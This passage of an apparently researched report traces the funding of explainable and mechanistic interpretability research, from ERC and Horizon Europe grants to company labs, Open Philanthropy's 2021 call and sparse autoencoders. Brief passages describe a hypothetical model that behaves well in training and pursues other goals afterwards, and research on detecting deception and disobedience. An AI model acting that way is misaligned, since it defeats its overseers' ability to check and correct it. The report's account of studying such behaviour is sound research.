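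The report then lists about 150 publications, 14 doctoral theses, 26 workshops, at least 42 keynote talks and an audience of over 30,000 scientists. Like the South Korean centre's totals, these don't show whether anyone received a better explanation. The report also says the project contributed to the AI Act's explainability requirements through work with legal and ethical experts. This is plausible, but the claim comes from the people who held the grant.

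The publication list, also in CORDIS, better shows what an ERC grant lets researchers do. Most titles concern rules, counterfactuals, medical decisions, privacy or fairness. One paper examines whether explanations of a whole model leak private data, a risk that a funder interested only in adoption might have preferred to ignore. FairShades uses explanations to look for unfairness in software that detects abusive language, which comes close to safety-relevant work. Other papers are far from the original question, such as one on route randomization and urban emissions and one on Dutch production networks. DARPA, which required monthly reports and prototypes, would probably have objected to studies so far from the project's subject.

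The ERC grant mostly supported a line of work that the group had already begun. LORE dates from 2018, a year before the grant started. So does the survey of explanation methods, which has over 7,000 citations and which the final report describes as a preliminary result of the team. The grant let the group extend its main idea to images, medical records and time series.

The ERC has since approved a smaller follow-on grant for ILLUME. According to the grant's summary in CORDIS, the team will apply the method to pharmacology and cancer research and make its interface easier to use. Biologists in those fields can use explanations to form new hypotheses, a purpose that has little to do with legal rights.

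### ADIX and "shallow" explanations

Francesca Toni of Imperial College London also won 2.5 million euros from the ERC, for a project called Argumentation-based Deep Interactive eXplanations (ADIX). The university's announcement, *€2.5m ERC Advanced grant to make AI more accessible* by Brogan, describes most research on explainable AI as engineering "shallow explanations" that reveal little about how algorithms reach their conclusions.

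Toni's alternative is computational argumentation, in which software represents a conclusion as the outcome of arguments that support or attack one another. For Ann, one argument might be that her debts are high for her income, and an argument attacking it might be that most of the debt is a student loan on which she has never missed a payment. LORE lets its user ask "what if?", but ADIX is supposed to let Ann or the bank employee dispute an argument, and to use the objection to refine its output.

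A "shallow" explanation could be one that is too thin for a person to question, or one that is only loosely connected to the model's computation. Interactive arguments are a sensible remedy for the first fault, but they don't automatically fix the second. If a system builds a debate alongside a neural network without checking that the network relies on the same considerations, it could produce a long, persuasive explanation that is untrue. ADIX's criticism of others could therefore also apply to ADIX itself, depending on how closely its arguments follow the model.

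Toni said that transparency would help users "better trust AI". The ERC thus gave the same amount to two projects with similar aims and quite different methods, as one might expect from a funder that doesn't set the topic.

### Thirty million euros become fifteen

The European Commission sets topics in Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme. It planned to offer 30 million euros for one of them, "Explainable and Robust AI", from November 2023, but cancelled the call on the day it was due to open. According to a notice collected in Ideal-ist's *Explainable and Robust AI (AI Data and Robotics Partnership) (RIA)*, the Commission was considering new topics to keep up with AI, possibly on generative AI and foundation models, the large models behind chatbots and image generators.

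The topic returned in April 2024 with a budget of 15 million euros, half the previous amount. Much of the wording was the same, but the Commission had added a paragraph about generative AI. According to CORDIS's *Explainable and Robust AI (AI Data and Robotics Partnership) (RIA)*, explaining the outputs of such systems is "normally not possible with current explainable AI methods". This is a remarkable statement from a funder that had paid for such methods for years, and it makes the timing of the budget cut odd.

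The Commission told applicants what kind of result it wanted by using technology readiness levels, a scale from a bare idea to a finished product. Projects had to start at level 2 or 3 and finish at 4 or 5. Dham, in *Explainable & Robust AI*, a set of slides for Indian applicants, gives the definitions:

| Level | What exists |
|---|---|
| 2 | A formulated concept |
| 3 | An experimental proof of concept |
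| 4 | A small prototype, validated in a laboratory |
| 5 | A larger prototype, validated in a realistic setting |

The call encouraged basic research too, but, as in DARPA's programme, a team that built no prototype would have fallen short.

According to the evaluation results on Ideal-ist's page, the 2024 call drew 131 proposals, of which 92 passed the quality threshold. Applicants requested 673 million euros for those 92, about 45 times the budget. The Commission had expected to fund two projects and selected three, about one proposal in 44, with a cut-off score of 15 out of 15.

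The competition may have influenced more people than the grants did. More than 120 teams planned a project on explainable or robust AI and found partners for it, but received no funding. Some of them presumably took the plan to another funder. But with such low odds of success, many teams may have just used the call's vocabulary to describe research they already wanted to do.

AIXPERT, one of the winners, has 7.5 million euros from Horizon Europe and the Swiss government, according to a 2025 announcement by Martel Innovate, which handles the project's communication. CORDIS's *Building trustworthy, explainable and accountable AI across models* describes a platform of AI agents that can wrap around other AI models of any internal design. One layer connects the agents to the outside world, another manages conversations with users, and the lowest contains "explainable multimodal foundation models".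 The partners will test the platform in healthcare, recruitment, manufacturing, educational robotics and the creative industries.

A wrapper that fits any model seems unlikely to solve the problem the Commission had just described, because a method that works with every design usually doesn't rely on the internals of any particular one. A solution would have to come from the lowest layer, but the project description gives the least detail on how that layer's models will become explainable. A platform with five pilots does fit the required readiness level very well.

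Another winner, RobustifAI, has a budget of around 9 million euros and 18 partners. Its objective, published by CORDIS, is to make generative AI robust, and doesn't mention explanations. Applicants could choose either robustness or explainability as their outcome, so the 15 million euros is an upper limit on what the call spent on explainability, and the actual amount was probably well below it.

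Since then explainability seems to have disappeared from the titles. One 2025 topic was for "robust and trustworthy" generative AI in robotics and industry (CORDIS, *Robust and trustworthy GenerativeAI for Robotics and industrial automation*). In January 2026 HaDEA, the EU agency that manages these grants, published a call whose two AI topics are about AI agents and robots (HaDEA, 2026). The wider programme for 2026 and 2027 still includes "trustworthy AI", according to Ideal-ist, and researchers can pursue explanations under such headings. Simula's *CEREBRA-AI* describes one project that does so with money from a 2025 topic. But explanation is only one of many ways for applicants to promise trustworthiness under a broad heading.

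### Explanation as a conversation, and a look inside speech models

National funders in Europe have supported research that fits neither the legal question nor the Commission's readiness levels. Since 2021, the German Research Foundation has funded Constructing Explainability, a centre run by the universities of Paderborn and Bielefeld, where computer scientists work with linguists, psychologists and sociologists.

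The centre starts from the view that people rarely explain things by handing over a finished text. Rohlfing, Cimiano and colleagues (2021) argue in *Explanation as a Social Practice* that the explainer and the listener construct an explanation together. The explainer watches for signs of confusion, which they call monitoring, and adds or removes support in response, which they call scaffolding. The listener's questions also change what the explanation is about. A bank employee who saw Ann frown at the word "creditworthiness" would naturally explain it, but a printed list of reasons can't respond to her confusion.

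This goes further than DARPA's interest in end users, since the user helps decide what counts as the explanation. It also makes success harder to measure, because explanation methods are difficult to compare when every conversation is different.

The Dutch consortium InDeep, funded by the Dutch Research Council and led by Willem Zuidema of the University of Amsterdam, studies the internals of models for text and sound. One of its studies is *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers*, by Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues (2023). In French, "livre" (book) and "livres" (books) sound the same, so a listener tells them apart by the word before, "le" or "les". The researchers wanted to know where in a speech recognition model this information reaches the noun. One way to find out is to blank out what the model takes from one word and measure how much its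 internal representation of the other word changes.

They found that the answer depends on the model's design. In models that have only an encoder, the part that turns sound into internal representations, the encoder combines the noun with the earlier cue. In models that also have a decoder, which writes the text, the decoder does most of the combining. The result is about mechanisms, and the researchers tested it. It won't help anyone contest a decision, and it isn't safety-relevant in this report's sense because a misspelt plural does little harm. But answering the Commission's complaint that current methods can't explain generative models would need this kind of research.

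### Britain pays for alignment

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025. The project funds work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as their developers and users intend. The institute wants to know whether a much more capable model might deceive or disobey the people in charge of it, whereas a court applying the European laws wants to know why a model refused Ann.

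Its research agenda includes interpretability among many other fields, such as complexity theory, game theory and cognitive science. A proposal to study a model's internals has to compete with proposals that don't study internals, and its case depends on whether the work would help keep AI under control. Later American calls, which require tests on large models, are closer to this agenda than to the Horizon topic.

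The money comes from governments, charities and companies. The first backers included Canada's AI safety institute, the foundation Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic, and OpenAI and Microsoft joined in early 2026. Most grants were to be between £50,000 and £1 million, far less than a Horizon consortium receives, although a consortium splits its money among many partners. Amazon's contribution includes computing credits, which are very useful to university groups that want to run experiments on large models.

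Anthropic and OpenAI are helping to pay for research on controlling the kind of models they sell. A pooled fund gives them less control than a direct grant would, because a government institute runs the selection. They still have influence through model access, since a project that has to change the internals of a leading commercial model needs the company's agreement as well as a grant.

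## How much university AI research companies pay for

Anthropic and OpenAI contribute openly to Britain's Alignment Project, but a lot of company support for academics is not publicised. Several researchers have tried to measure it from CVs, funding statements, author affiliations and citations, counting people and papers rather than money. Their results range from one paper in ten having a company tie to nearly every researcher having had one during their career, depending on what counts as a tie.

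### Professors at four universities

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) looked up the 267 tenure-track research professors in computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They recorded whether each had ever won a grant or award from any of 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, Samsung and OpenAI. They then also counted company money received as a student or postdoc, and any past job at one of the companies, including internships.

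| Group | Company grant or award, where known | Same, as a share of the whole group | Any company tie, where known | Same, as a share of the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science professors | 77 of 149 (52%) | 29% | 125 of 148 (84%) | 47% |
| Those working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 36% | 75 of 85 (88%) | 56% |
| Those with a paper on AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 39% | 32 of 33 (97%) | 65% |

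Abdalla and Abdalla could not tell, for 118 of the 267 professors, whether the professor had received a company grant. The true share with company grants could therefore be anywhere from 29%, if none of the 118 had received one, to 73%, if all of them had.

The two researchers were mainly worried about AI ethics, but professors who write about ethics were no more likely to have a company grant than AI professors in general. Companies seem to fund AI academics broadly, with little sign in these numbers that they single out potential critics. The count also doesn't distinguish grants by date or subject, so a Microsoft award for database research fifteen years ago counts the same as a current grant to study fairness.

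### The tobacco comparison

Abdalla and Abdalla compare this funding with the tobacco industry's. In 1954, as evidence grew that smoking causes lung cancer, cigarette companies ran an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers promising to cooperate with public health experts. They also set up a research council, which by 1986 boasted of over $130 million in support and nearly 2,600 papers. Much of that science was good, but the people who chose the grants, usually lawyers, rejected proposals which accepted that smoking was dangerous. They paid for research on other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds, and moved money from the effects of smoking to the basic science of cancer.

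That last tactic is the closest parallel to the charge about interpretability. A company with something to hide can pay for good research on a question that doesn't threaten it. For example, it might fund studies of how image networks recognise wheels, but none on whether its chatbot deceives people. We can't tell from Abdalla and Abdalla's work whether this happens, because the data cover who received money but not what it was for.

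The comparison has several weaknesses, and Abdalla and Abdalla concede some of them. Historians know what tobacco lawyers were doing because litigation forced the release of internal documents in 1998. Abdalla and Abdalla had no such documents for AI grants, so they don't claim that technology companies set out to influence academics. They cite leaked instructions telling Google's scientists to "strike a positive tone", but those scientists were employees, and the suggestion that grants to professors go through similar checks is a guess.

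Abdalla and Abdalla also accept that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and that the damage from an algorithm is harder to demonstrate than a death from smoking. Academics who want to criticise a company's system often need the company's permission to examine it, so even a hostile researcher can end up with ties to the company. Abdalla and Abdalla say they chose tobacco as a comparison partly for the "negative gut reaction" it provokes. That reaction may get readers to take conflicts of interest seriously, but it isn't evidence that the tobacco and technology industries behave alike.

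Interpretability research also differs from tobacco research in its funders' incentives. A cigarette company had little to gain from proof that its product caused cancer, whereas a company that sells an AI model benefits from learning why the model fails, because it loses customers when that happens. The company may still prefer to keep the answer private. But Google let its staff publish the best-known criticism of saliency maps, and it is hard to imagine the tobacco council allowing something similar.

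The tobacco comparison works better against a common defence of company funding, that peer review will protect research from bias. Academics made this argument to Abdalla and Abdalla. But medical journals had peer review too, and public health researchers did not think it solved the tobacco problem.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) uses the comparison to argue instead that industries facing regulation demand more evidence in order to delay it. This can be true even if no professor ever changes topic. However, the paper's caption to Abdalla and Abdalla's chart states that the large majority of computer science faculty have been funded or employed by these companies, without mentioning that the data cover four elite universities or that the confirmed cases were 125 of 267.

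### Funding statements in 49,811 papers

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) counted papers instead of people. It used Scopus, a large database of publications, to identify the funders acknowledged in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. One person classified the more common funders by hand, and software compared the rest with a list of company names. Despite its title, the study counted any for-profit funder, not just large technology companies.

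Companies funded 0.6% of the papers in 1998, 4% in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. Over the last five years of the data, companies funded about 10% on average, public bodies and charities supported 51%, and the rest named no funder. The drop after 2020 could mean that companies were paying for less research, or that they had begun to release their work themselves instead of through conferences. The data end in 2022, before nearly all of the boom that followed ChatGPT.

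Company-funded papers get more citations, with a median of 86, compared with 44 for papers with public or charitable funding and 10 for papers with no recorded funder. Gnewuch and colleagues also report that 12% of company-funded papers had a high citation impact, against 4% and 2% for the other groups, but that comparison is misleading. They appear to have divided each group's h5-index by its number of papers. The company-funded group had an h5-index of 570, which means that 570 of its 4,801 papers (12%) had at least 570 citations each. The group with public or charitable funding had an index of 893, so its papers needed at least 893 citations each to count.

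Smaller groups also score higher on this measure automatically. If the 25,190 publicly funded papers were split at random into two halves, each half would contain about 446 papers with at least 893 citations, and more with slightly fewer, so its index would be higher than 446. The "high impact" share would therefore be higher in each half than in the full set, even though the papers were the same.

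The medians are a fairer guide, but they don't show that company money makes papers better. Companies may choose researchers who already attract attention, and they favour popular subjects such as language and vision. Gnewuch and colleagues report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations and say that funding explains 13.3% of the variance, but the share explained is usually calculated by squaring the correlation, which gives less than 2%.

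The title also claims "greater insularity". Company-funded papers cite each other about two percentage points more than an average across all three groups would predict. But publicly funded papers and unfunded papers favour their own group even more, so the company-funded group is the least insular of the three on this measure. The recency bias in the title exists but is small, as the average work cited in a company-funded paper is 4.79 years old, about seven weeks newer than the 4.92-year average for a publicly funded one.

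### What a funding statement leaves out

A funding statement is usually a good record of formal grants, because funders and journals usually require one. *Tracking developments in artificial intelligence research* found funding statements in 66.9% of 339,347 AI articles published from 2009 to 2020 and listed in Web of Science. These statements name the sponsor and often the grant number, but not the amount, so in a count of funders, KakaoBank's grant to KAIST would count the same as the state project that funded the same work, even though the state project was over 140 times larger.

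Other kinds of company support may not be declared at all. If a company gives a university group free time on its servers, no money changes hands, and the authors may mention it only in passing or forget to. An internship pays a student rather than a project, so when the student returns to university and writes a paper using methods learned at the company, there is no grant to declare. Researchers who download a company's model cite it as they would any earlier work and don't list the company as a sponsor, even if the model cost more to train than their laboratory spends in a decade.

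Gnewuch and colleagues therefore treat their figures as a lower bound. Scopus also lacked three of the conferences they wanted, including NeurIPS, perhaps the most prestigious in machine learning, so they used others. Some of the growth since 1998 may just reflect better records. Web of Science, another database, has funding information only from mid-2008. If Scopus has similar gaps in its early data, the 0.6% figure is too low.

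Funders' names also make it hard to count how much research companies pay for. Gnewuch and colleagues had to sort 78,333 names. They also thank the VW Foundation, which is a charity although it is named after a carmaker. *Linking Global Science Funding to Research Publications* (2026) comes with software for matching the many versions of a funder's name. It also cites a comparison of funding information for medical articles in Scopus, Web of Science and PubMed, which found that the three databases disagree.

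### Interns and borrowed models in language research

Two studies of natural language processing, the field that develops software for human language, looked for the ties that funding statements miss. They aren't fully independent of the studies above. Mohamed Abdalla worked on both of these and on the tobacco comparison, and Jan Philip Wahle and Terry Ruas worked on one of these and on the Scopus count.

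*The Elephant in the Room* (Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues, 2023) searched 78,187 papers for authors employed by the 100 largest technology companies on the New York Stock Exchange. The share of papers with at least one such author rose from 1.5% in 1995 to 5% in 2017 and 14% in 2022. OpenAI is not on the exchange, so the study didn't count its researchers.

Abdalla and colleagues also read the CVs and websites of 681 people who had published at ACL, the field's main conference, in 2022. Of the professors with enough information online, 66% had received company funding. The figure was 72% in the United States, 69% in China and 38% in Europe. Among students, 74% had held a company scholarship or internship, and in Europe 65% had. They wonder whether younger Europeans are becoming more dependent on companies. Part of the gap between students and professors must come from the definitions, since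 internships count for students but not for professors. Still, many students spend time at a company before they choose their own research programme, and a database of grants would miss most of that.

Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues (2023), in *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?*, examined 100 random papers from EMNLP 2022, another leading language conference. Forty-four had at least one author from a company. This measure is generous, because one company employee among several professors is enough. When they classified papers by the majority of authors, only 23 came from companies. Gnewuch and colleagues found company funding in only 11% of language papers from 2018 to 2022, so the choice of measure can change the answer as much as fourfold.

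Eighty-seven of the 100 papers used a pre-trained model, one already trained on a large amount of text, as did 43 of the 50 papers written entirely by academics. Companies had produced nearly all of these models and most of the recent datasets and record scores that the papers relied on, though only 13.3% of the field's papers in 2022 had a company author.

Of the four studies, only this one has a figure for interpretability. Aitken and colleagues put just 17 papers in a category called "Interpretability & Analysis". Academics wrote 11 of them (22% of the academic papers), five had a company author (11% of the company papers) and one came from a non-profit. In a sample this small, the difference between the percentages could easily be due to chance. The category is also wider than interpretability, since it includes any paper that takes apart an existing method to learn more about it. Aitken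 and colleagues suggest that academics favour such work because it needs relatively little computing power, a reason unrelated to who funds it.

None of the four studies shows how much interpretability research companies pay for, or whether their money pushes it towards pictures or away from safety. Aitken and colleagues say they haven't proved "capture", their word for companies steering a field to suit themselves. Proving it would require showing what researchers would have studied without the companies' influence. They suggest comparing periods or subfields with more and less company involvement.

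### What academics gain

Company ties have benefits. Aitken and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Gulbrandsen and Smeby, which found that professors with industry funding published more than other professors. Companies may choose professors who are already productive, but it is hard to argue that the money stops them from doing research. Abdalla and colleagues credit companies with sponsoring conferences and with many of the field's important advances. Companies also give away software such as PyTorch, a library from Meta that AI researchers use widely.

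The most valuable thing companies give interpretability researchers may be their models. Aitken and colleagues cite a 2020 estimate that training a model with 11 billion weights costs well over $1.3 million. Tripathy and Buckmann used a Gemma model of about that size to study mortgage decisions, and they could download it for free. Few grants would have covered training a model like it.

The drawback is that a company decides which models to release, and so which ones outsiders can examine internally. This probably shapes what people study at least as much as grants do, but it wouldn't appear in a list of sponsors. Papers with a company author were also less likely to come with public code or data in Aitken and colleagues' sample (75%, compared with 94% of academic papers).

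### Who funds explainable AI papers?

A ranking of the funders named in explainable AI papers would be more useful here than figures for AI as a whole, but the available surveys of the field don't rank funders. *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (Jacovi, 2023) covers 5,199 papers and tracks their number, citations and collaborations. *A Bibliometric Analysis of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Shrinivasa, Swamy and colleagues, 2026) ranks authors, institutions and countries across 1,521 papers. The United States came first with 373 papers, followed by the United Kingdom with 167 and Germany with 151. South Korea had 77, despite its national programme.

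DARPA appears in their list of influential organisations, with three papers and 3,024 citations. But the list is based on authors' employers, so it counts papers by DARPA's own staff, such as David Gunning, and not those by the eleven teams it paid. The sample is also far from complete. Shrinivasa and colleagues cite an earlier count of 13,961 records in Web of Science.

Gnewuch and colleagues provide the closest thing to a ranking of funders, covering AI papers and the work connected to them by citations. The European Union's Horizon 2020 programme came first with 3% of all mentions, followed by Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and the German Research Foundation with 1.8% each. All three are public. Surprisingly, neither the American nor the Chinese national science foundation made the top three, possibly because their names are spelled in many different ways.

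Someone could build a proper ranking of explainable AI's funders from OpenAlex, the open database where Shrinivasa and colleagues found their papers, because it now includes funding information. But the results would need careful reading. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), for example, acknowledges the US National Science Foundation, a Singaporean government programme, several private foundations and Amazon Web Services. A ranking would therefore list Amazon as a funder of explainable AI, although the title of its award is about identifying social causes of ill health. The paper also acknowledges using Anthropic's and OpenAI's tools for editing and brainstorming, so a careless search for company names would wrongly count both firms as sponsors.

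## Company labs and foundations pay for mechanistic work, from 2020

OpenAI and then Anthropic paid for most of the early work in mechanistic interpretability through salaries, and much of it appeared on blogs and company websites instead of in journals, so a count of funding statements would miss most of it. State programmes funded some research on mechanisms, such as KAIST's work on circuits and the Dutch study of speech models, but company researchers and one foundation did far more to set the agenda.

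### From image circuits to language models

In March 2020, Olah, Goh and colleagues at OpenAI published *Zoom In*, which moved from studying single units to studying the connections between them. They claimed that networks contain meaningful features, that the weights connect these features into circuits people can understand, and that similar features and circuits turn up in different networks.

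In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a set of slides from the same year, Olah describes the work as reverse engineering and remarks that this "generally isn't what interpretability research aims to do". It involves first understanding all the neurons, then the weights that connect them. One image network has a wheel detector that feeds into a car detector. Cars have wheels at the bottom, so the weights between the two should be positive at the bottom of the car detector's field of view and nowhere else. Anyone can check this against the weights, which makes it a better claim than "this picture looks like a wheel".

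Olah also coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" for the field that companies would promote over the next six years. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Olah wanted to distinguish circuits from saliency maps, which were attracting more and more criticism.

Several of the circuits researchers then left for Anthropic, a new company, and in 2021 began studying transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. Transformers contain attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones. The best-known finding from this period concerns induction heads. Given the sequence ABABA, some heads locate an earlier A, others attend to what followed it, and the model predicts B. This would let a model that has read "Ann Lee" once predict "Lee" when "Ann" appears again. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that induction heads explain only part of the process. A stricter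 account would also show how the model detects the repetition and gets from the earlier B to its prediction.

### What Open Philanthropy asked applicants to show

In October 2021 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for research on AI alignment. It offered up to $1 million over at most two years, and anyone could apply.

Olah wrote *Interpretability*, the section of the foundation's call that Bergal and Beckstead (2021) published on its behalf. A company researcher therefore set the terms on which a foundation would pay academics, and those terms fitted their own method. The call stated openly that most of the work would probably be "in a similar vein to Circuits".

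It argued that testing can catch the failures people think to test for, but not the others. In the worst case, a model might behave well during training because it understands that it is in training, then pursue different goals afterwards. Software engineers catch unexpected problems by reading code, so the call asked for methods that would let people read a neural network in a similar way. Projects had to meet six conditions:

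- They should translate a network's weights into algorithms that people can understand.
- A rigorous account of a small part of a model was better than a looser account of the whole.
- The method should be able to discover algorithms nobody expected, without assuming in advance what the network computes.
- It should work on standard, widely used networks.
- It should have a plausible path to a full understanding of a network.
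- The effort it needs should not explode as models grow.

DARPA had required a prototype and tests on users. Olah's conditions mention neither, and they don't require pictures or a test on harmful behaviour. The call lists safety questions "of particular interest", such as whether a model is deliberately deceiving its users, but it accepted any work that made general progress. A project on how a network detects curves, which is rigorous but not safety-relevant, would have qualified.

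The long-term goal was to understand one modern network completely. The call suggested that researchers could prove they had done this by explaining every neuron in terms of the neurons in the layer before, explaining every weight, or rebuilding the network by hand from their theory without looking at the original. The last test would be very hard to fake. Olah estimated that researchers understood about 30% of the neurons in InceptionV1, an image network, and that the largest circuit anyone had explained contained about 50,000 weights. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has about eight million times as many weights.

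The call recommended looking for new features and circuits as starter projects because a researcher could "reliably find" something interesting. This is sensible advice for a student, but it also encourages many small successes that may never make it possible to audit a large model.

Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* put total funding across all research directions in the call at $14.5 million in April 2022, a figure the foundation later raised to $15.7 million. It lists five of the 23 recipients under interpretability: David Bau of Northeastern University, Eugene Belilovsky of Concordia, Ruth Fong of Princeton, Surya Ganguli of Stanford and Roger Grosse of Toronto. The list doesn't give individual sums, but if all 23 had received equal amounts, interpretability would have received about $3.4 million.

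Bau had been studying the insides of neural networks since Network Dissection at MIT, so in this case the foundation was funding someone who already did this kind of research. It later gave Northeastern another $562,128 over two years for Bau's work on language models.

### Two communities and one fashionable label

Olah's contrast with saliency maps made more sense for image networks, where heat maps were the usual method, than for language models. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who come from academic natural language processing (NLP), describe a field that had been studying the inner workings of such models since about 2016. Its workshop, BlackboxNLP, began in 2018, and by 2020 the main NLP conference had an interpretability track.

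One of its standard methods was probing, in which a researcher trains a small classifier to read some fact, such as whether a word is a noun, from a layer's internal activity. If the classifier succeeds, the activity contains that information. Academics had also found that probes can mislead. Some badly designed ones seemed to extract more information from random activity than from a trained model's activity.

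The people who followed Anthropic's work into language models mostly came from elsewhere, and many joined because they feared AI threatened human survival. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against publishing in the usual venues because understanding models better might speed up the development of dangerous capabilities. It isn't surprising that many academics didn't know this community existed.

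Researchers already working on interpretability noticed when mechanistic researchers began submitting papers to conferences. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, complained that one paper ignored about five years of earlier work, including better baselines. Jacob Andreas wrote that "it's that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Yoav Artzi, who received money from the same Open Philanthropy call under a different heading, said that an ability one group had reported was probably not new.

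*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, gives the opposing argument that detailed mechanistic explanations offer deeper insight into how a model behaves. Neel Nanda, who wrote a popular guide for beginners, said the field "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste. Saphra and Wiegreffe find the boundary between mechanistic and other interpretability work hard to defend. Nanda's guide classified activation patching, which copies activity from one run of a model into another to see what changes, as mechanistic, but did not classify the paper it credited for the technique that way. Saphra and Wiegreffe still accept that mechanistic researchers made real discoveries. Language researchers had already described individual attention heads, but the work on induction heads explained how pairs of them work together.

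By 2024 many language researchers had started calling their own work mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe explain why: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients." Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money, had put millions of dollars into mechanistic work.

The new label "mechanistic" makes it harder to measure the effect of the funding. Someone who analysed attention heads in 2019 could do much the same work in 2024 and call it mechanistic, so a count of "mechanistic" papers would overstate the growth. Some of the growth was real, because new people joined the field and brought energy. Saphra and Wiegreffe warn that part of the funding could vanish if the safety community loses faith in the approach.

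### How a sparse autoencoder works

It is hard to explain a network in terms of its neurons when a single neuron responds to cats, foxes and cars. The 2021 call suggested that networks represent more features than they have neurons by storing the features as overlapping patterns, each spread across several neurons. It asked whether researchers could "unfold" a network so that each unit would represent one thing.

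From 2023 the most popular attempt was the sparse autoencoder. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, describe it as a way to rebuild a model's internal activity from a few features at a time. Imagine a layer with only two neurons, and a sparse autoencoder that has learned three features. Each feature has a direction, which is the pattern of activity it stands for:

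| Feature | Direction |
|---|---|
| Bridges | (1, 0) |
| San Francisco | (0, 1) |
| The Golden Gate Bridge | (0.6, 0.8) |

1. Researchers run a lot of text through the model and record the layer's activity. One sentence produces 3 in the first neuron and 4 in the second, or (3, 4).
2. The encoder, the first half of the autoencoder, gives each feature a score. It multiplies the two activities by learned weights, adds a learned constant and turns any negative result into zero. Here "bridges" gets 3 − 0.75 × 4 = 0, and "San Francisco" gets 4 − 4/3 × 3 = 0. "The Golden Gate Bridge" gets 2.5 × 3 + 2.5 × 4 − 12.5 = 5.
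3. The decoder, the second half, multiplies each score by the feature's direction and adds up the results: 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). It has rebuilt the original activity exactly.
4. The training software calculates a loss, a number it tries to make as small as possible:

   loss = squared error of the rebuilt activity + λ × sum of the scores

The researchers choose λ, which sets how heavily to penalise the use of features. If λ is 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The software adjusts the encoder and decoder to lower the loss, and repeats this for a huge number of recorded activities. After training, a person or another language model reads the passages on which each feature scores highest and replaces its number with a name, such as "bridges" for feature number one.

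Scoring "bridges" 3 and "San Francisco" 4 would also rebuild the activity (3, 4), but the loss would be 0.1 × 7 = 0.7. Both descriptions fit the activity perfectly, so training produces the single feature only because of the penalty. The features that come out therefore depend partly on what the researchers chose to penalise, and nobody has a list of a model's true features to compare them with.

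The penalty also distorts the scores. If the Golden Gate feature scores 4.95 instead of 5, the squared error rises to 0.0025 but the penalty falls to 0.495. The total is 0.4975, slightly lower than the original 0.5, so training makes features look weaker than they are. Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind redesigned the encoder to reduce this bias.

### Golden Gate Claude

In May 2024 Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. EA Crux Project's *Technical AI Safety Research* reports tens of millions of features, including some for errors in code, deceptive behaviour and the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic then turned up the bridge feature and briefly let the public talk to the altered model, called Golden Gate Claude. The model mentioned the bridge in answers on almost any subject, and when people asked what it looked like, it said it was the bridge.

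This was both a publicity stunt and an intervention test. If the label had been wrong, turning up the feature would have made the chatbot talk about something else or produce nonsense. No saliency map faces such a public test. But the test shows only what happens when somebody pushes one feature far beyond its normal range. It doesn't show that Anthropic could use the "deception" features to catch Claude deceiving anyone.

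*EIS XIII* (2024), a review published the same month, makes that complaint. It calls the research a set of illustrative examples, "streetlight demos" and "cherry-picked proofs of concept". A streetlight demo tackles a problem because it is easy to study, like looking for lost keys under a lamp because the light is better there. The review accepts that such examples are useful for science but says Anthropic had not shown that sparse autoencoders could compete with other methods at finding and fixing problems. It also objects to how Anthropic promoted the research in the name of safety. The criticism is fair, and it applies to more than Anthropic. An appealing result about a bridge is much easier to produce than a convincing one about deception, because everyone can tell when a chatbot is talking about a bridge.

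Sparse autoencoders still spread quickly, and Anthropic didn't need to give out grants to start this. Saphra and Wiegreffe list eleven works that followed up on Anthropic's 2023 research on the method, and note that language researchers had already been interested in sparse features for years.

### Borrowed models and ready-made features

Few universities could have done mechanistic work without free models, and even with them, most studied small ones. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) recorded the largest open-weight model (one whose weights anybody can download) in each of 184 interpretability papers. They compared the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gets 25%. Of the papers since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40%, although much better open models were available by then. Findings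 about such weak models may not hold for the ones that people use.

Size is the main obstacle. Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per weight, so a laboratory needs at least eleven 80-gigabyte graphics processors just to hold it, and then has to write the software that splits the model between them.

Google DeepMind also released Gemma Scope, a free collection of sparse autoencoders already trained on its Gemma models. Training autoencoders for every layer of a model is expensive, but university groups can now download these instead. The two Bank of England researchers who studied names in mortgage decisions downloaded them. Google gave the researchers no money, but its releases affected which model they studied and one of the methods they tried.

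Flaws in a company's tools also carry over into the studies that use them. DeepMind trained the Gemma Scope autoencoders for the chat version of Gemma on ordinary text formatted as users' messages, with none of the model's own replies. The team later suspected that the autoencoders had missed features specific to conversation, a problem that would also affect any chatbot study that relied on them.

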